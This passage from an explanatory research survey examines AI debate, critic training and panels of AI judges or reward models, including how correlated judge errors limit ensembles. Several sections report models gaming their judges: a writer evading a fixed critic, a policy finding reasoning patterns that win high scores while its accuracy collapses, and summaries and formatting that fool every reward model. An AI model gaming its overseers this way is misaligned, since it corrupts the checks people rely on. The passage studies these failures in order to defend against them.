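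The results varied by problem. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, because they contained a worked example on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critiques contained no such example, and selecting them made things worse. The main experiment had only 28 questions. The critics also could not think in private before writing, so they sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one.

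In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, a proposer trained against a fixed critic did no better than one trained without a critic, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train both together. The two findings may be compatible, because a fixed critic might be good enough for selection but not for training. Selection picks from existing solutions one question at a time, whereas training can teach the proposer a general way of getting past a particular critic.

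An experiment on factual writing in *RLAC* (2025) fits this explanation. A critic picks out a claim that may be wrong, and an outside validator checks it. When the critic was fixed, the writer learned to avoid the kinds of claims it usually picked, and the pass rate rose quickly to about 0.81. The text contained fewer errors, but also fewer correct facts. When the critic trained alongside the writer, the pass rate reached only about 0.6 by round 16, because the critic kept finding real errors. That writer stated more correct facts and fewer false ones.

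### Training a prover and an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, one side divides a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. This format has stronger theoretical guarantees than an ordinary exchange of speeches. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate this way on questions about long reading passages. Larger commercial models checked the final claims.

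Training had almost no effect. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and did not trend upward, even though it was trained with the larger models' judgments of which claims were true. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly zero or negative. In a debate that Guan and Hou reproduce, the smaller claims have little to do with the larger ones they are supposed to support, and the estimator gives each a probability near 50%.

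Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and say it doesn't refute the theory. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models, but their evidence for this is weak. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts isn't really playing the game, so the experiment can't show which strategies the game would reward in a capable model. Training the largest model for 120 steps took four days, which limited what they could try. The experiment does show that proving which strategies are best doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

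### Questions without an answer key

For maths problems with known answers, training a model on the answers works better than debate. Developers want debate for work such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and decisions about competing values. Kenton and colleagues did not test such tasks, and they warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning when no calculation can settle the matter.

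Maths puts the critic at one disadvantage, however. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. A flawed solution can still reach the right number, so finding a flaw isn't enough, and the judge may have to solve the problem. If the task were to write a sound argument, a single flaw could settle the debate, as Irving and colleagues originally hoped.

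But an open-ended task also gives the critic more to object to, because every research plan leaves something out. A critic that quibbled over the wording of maths problems could find a true but trivial objection to any plan, and the judge would have to decide how much each objection matters. The writer model in *RLAC* had no complete answer key either, but its text contained separate facts that an outside validator could check. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, the writer's accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A research plan or a moral judgment contains fewer claims that a validator could check.

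For tasks like these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training smaller models against a weaker AI judge and using a stronger one in place of the answer key. This would be cheap, but a model may learn a trick that fools both judges, as happened in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment. Experts could check a sample of answers instead, if the developers can afford to hire them and the experts agree with each other.

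Without such a check, developers would also struggle to balance the game. They could tell from the rewards alone if a critic was winning nearly every debate. But if it won 40% of them, they couldn't tell whether the judge was being fooled, because they wouldn't know how many of the answers deserved to lose.

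## Do more judges cancel out each other's biases?

A developer who can't tell whether a model is fooling its judge could add more judges and hope they make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same things.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The chance that exactly i of them are right is

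C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of n. Adding this up for every i above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

If nine judges are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. With three such judges, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Adding enough judges can bring the figure as close to 100% as desired.

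If p is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 27% of the time. This matters when a participant can choose what to put before the panel, because judges who are right 80% of the time overall may be right much less often about the answers it chooses.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

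AI judges learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Researchers measure this on questions with known answers, marking each judge's answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation ρ between two judges' marks is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong.

If k judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

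σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For independent judges it would be σ²/k. The panel's average is therefore as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which is called the effective number of judges. With a correlation of 0.2, nine judges are worth about 3.5 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No panel with that correlation can be worth more than 1/0.2, or 5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were worth 1.96.

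The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but with independent errors this would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

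Some of these items are debatable, so a judge who differs from most people may not be wrong. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. Ten answers drawn at random from the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors the people, because any mistake that most of them shared counted as the right answer.

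Shared errors are common well beyond this panel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. Even models that erred independently would match more often than random picks, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is more telling that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

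Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because nearly everyone errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

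Combining small models also barely improves accuracy. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested every possible jury of three from the five best of 16 small judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than its best member, but used three times the computation.

### What an average correlation leaves out

Two panels with the same average correlation between judges' errors can differ in how often the majority is wrong and how often every judge is wrong. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20 of 100 questions, and any two of them are both wrong about 4. Independent errors would overlap this much, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If every pair shares the same 4 errors, the majority is wrong on 4 questions, and all three judges are wrong together on each of them. If each pair shares a different 4, the majority is wrong on 12 questions,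 but all three judges are never wrong together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number.

The average correlation between judges can even fall as a panel gets less reliable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built a panel of ten judges from five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways. To imitate a bias that affects part of the panel, they changed the answer key for up to 20% of the questions, choosing questions where the judges that tend to favour an answer for its position had picked the answer that the new key marked wrong. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation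 fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4.

### Rewarding a model for the panel's shared errors

These measurements used ordinary answers that weren't written to please the panel. Training a model on the panel's verdicts changes the mix of answers it gives.

Suppose each of nine judges wrongly accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers, independently of the others. One wrong answer in a hundred has some feature, perhaps a confident closing line, that makes all nine accept it. A developer who tested this panel would find a correlation of only 0.04 between any two judges' errors, and an effective number of nearly seven independent judges. The majority would accept about 3% of wrong answers.

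Now suppose a model trains on the majority's verdicts. Its ordinary wrong answers are rewarded 2% of the time, while wrong answers with the feature are always rewarded, so training makes the feature more common. Once half of the wrong answers have it, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.67, the panel is only as informative as 1.4 independent judges, and the majority accepts 51% of wrong answers. The judges haven't changed, but the model now gives them more of the answers that they all get wrong.

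A similar calculation works for scores. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers, the standard deviation was 1 point for quality and 2 points for the judge's error. A single judge picked a winner 1.1 points better than average. Averaging the scores of nine independent judges would raise this to 2.1 points, but only to 1.5 if their errors had Kohli's correlation. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would raise it only to 1.6.

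The nine correlated judges overrate their winner by 2.7 points on average. In the simplest model, that correlation implies that 39% of each judge's error variance comes from an error they all share, and this shared error accounts for 85% of the overrating. Averaging removes most of the judges' separate errors, so the error left to exploit is mostly the shared one.

### Panels of reward models

Researchers began testing panels under this pressure in 2023, and the early results were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues' design, in which small reward models imitate a large one that stands in for human judgment. They trained five small models that differed only in their random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

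With the lowest score or the penalty, quality did not decline even when the small models selected the best of 12,500 answers. With the plain average, quality declined if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, those first two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent a decline. But the large model's scores counted as the truth, so any bias it shared with the small models could not show up as an error.

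Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), where they trained their reward models mostly on real human preferences. Panels did better than single reward models, especially when the members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text). But some tricks worked on every member. Models trained for factual summaries wrote very short ones, those trained for good summaries wrote long ones, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

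*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) later used language models as the judges to train a small Qwen model on school maths problems. Four models, including the one being trained, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of those probabilities. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, much as it had with a single judge. The model had found patterns of reasoning that led most of the judges to give high probabilities whether or not the answer was right.

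Their formula already lowers the reward sharply when one judge gives an answer a low score. If three judges give an answer 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Zhou's panel, which accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it, was also easy to fool.

### Choosing more varied judges

An obvious remedy is to use judges from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

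p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. In this case, finding more accurate judges helps much more than finding more varied ones.

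Gorbett and colleagues found about the same thing in 15 open-weight models. They read each model's opinion of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is worth testing the judges one plans to use.

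In Hossain and colleagues' panel of ten, which was worth 3.51 judges, varying the prompt style made no difference to the correlation. The effect of model family differed between datasets. Adding a second copy of a judge, trained from a different random seed, raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. They also compared small models with some of the leading ones on the same 400 questions:

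| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All 11 of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number gave the best verdicts. Its three members came from different companies and shared many of their errors but made few overall. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel of 11 did best. The effective number measures how much the members add to each other, so a developer also needs to know how good each member is.

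### Lowest scores and weighted votes

Taking the lowest score works if at least one judge does not overrate the answer. It is best suited to a panel with one lenient member, such as the one Keeman and Keeman (2026) describe in *aipsy-judge*, where three models graded chatbot conversations about mental health. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. Averaging the three models' scores carries some of Gemini's leniency into the final score, whereas taking the lowest would not. The evidence that Gemini was too lenient comes from one psychologist's ratings, and Keeman and Keeman also promote their own judge model in the study.

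Using the lowest score means one unreasonably harsh judge can give a good answer a bad score. Eisenstein and colleagues found this rule worse than the others they tried. It also doesn't help when every judge overrates an answer.

Penalising disagreement also fails to detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5, with every judge 3 points too generous. The scores are the same either way, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

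They also compared several aggregation rules by having five reward models choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges based on their errors each picked one for 10.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Using all five judges instead of one raised the figure by 2.8 percentage points on average. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, and 59% of the problems had no correct solution to pick, so the differences might be larger with stronger models.

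Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy raised the accuracy of the majority vote in Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting votes by confidence also changed few verdicts in Carro and colleagues' human juries. Confidence weighting helps when the judges who are right are also more confident, but not when an answer makes the whole panel confidently wrong, because there are then no correct votes to give more weight to.

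### Giving judges different information

Nine judges who read the same misleading summary of a bridge's construction may all conclude that the bridge will open on time. Sending one of them to look at the bridge could help more than having nine more people read the summary. None of the panels above tested this, because their members all judged the same material.

Asking judges to think harder about that material is not a substitute. When Kohli had the nine models reason step by step, their correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel became slightly less accurate. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, reading models' internal activity didn't make their errors more independent either. It reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate than the models' written answers.

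Asking additional questions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each judge about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If two judges accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. But if both consistently say that 61 is the larger number, the check misses their shared error. The check therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, which can be far below the true number when judges rarely contradict themselves.

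Rentschler and Roberts got the most promising result by showing the judge the true answer for a small share of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, the model's accuracy stayed stable through long training, and with 1% it fell only slightly. They appear to have tried this only on school maths, and with the model judging itself rather than with the panel of four.

This resembles the spot checks by a trusted grader that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended for peer prediction. A phrase that makes a judge accept any answer stops working when the judge can detect that the answer is wrong, and the model isn't told in advance which problems those will be. So few of these problems may have been enough because the reward is logarithmic, so one confident rejection lowers it by more than many small gains in approval raise it. The developer still has to obtain true answers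 for the kinds of problem on which the model might learn to cheat.
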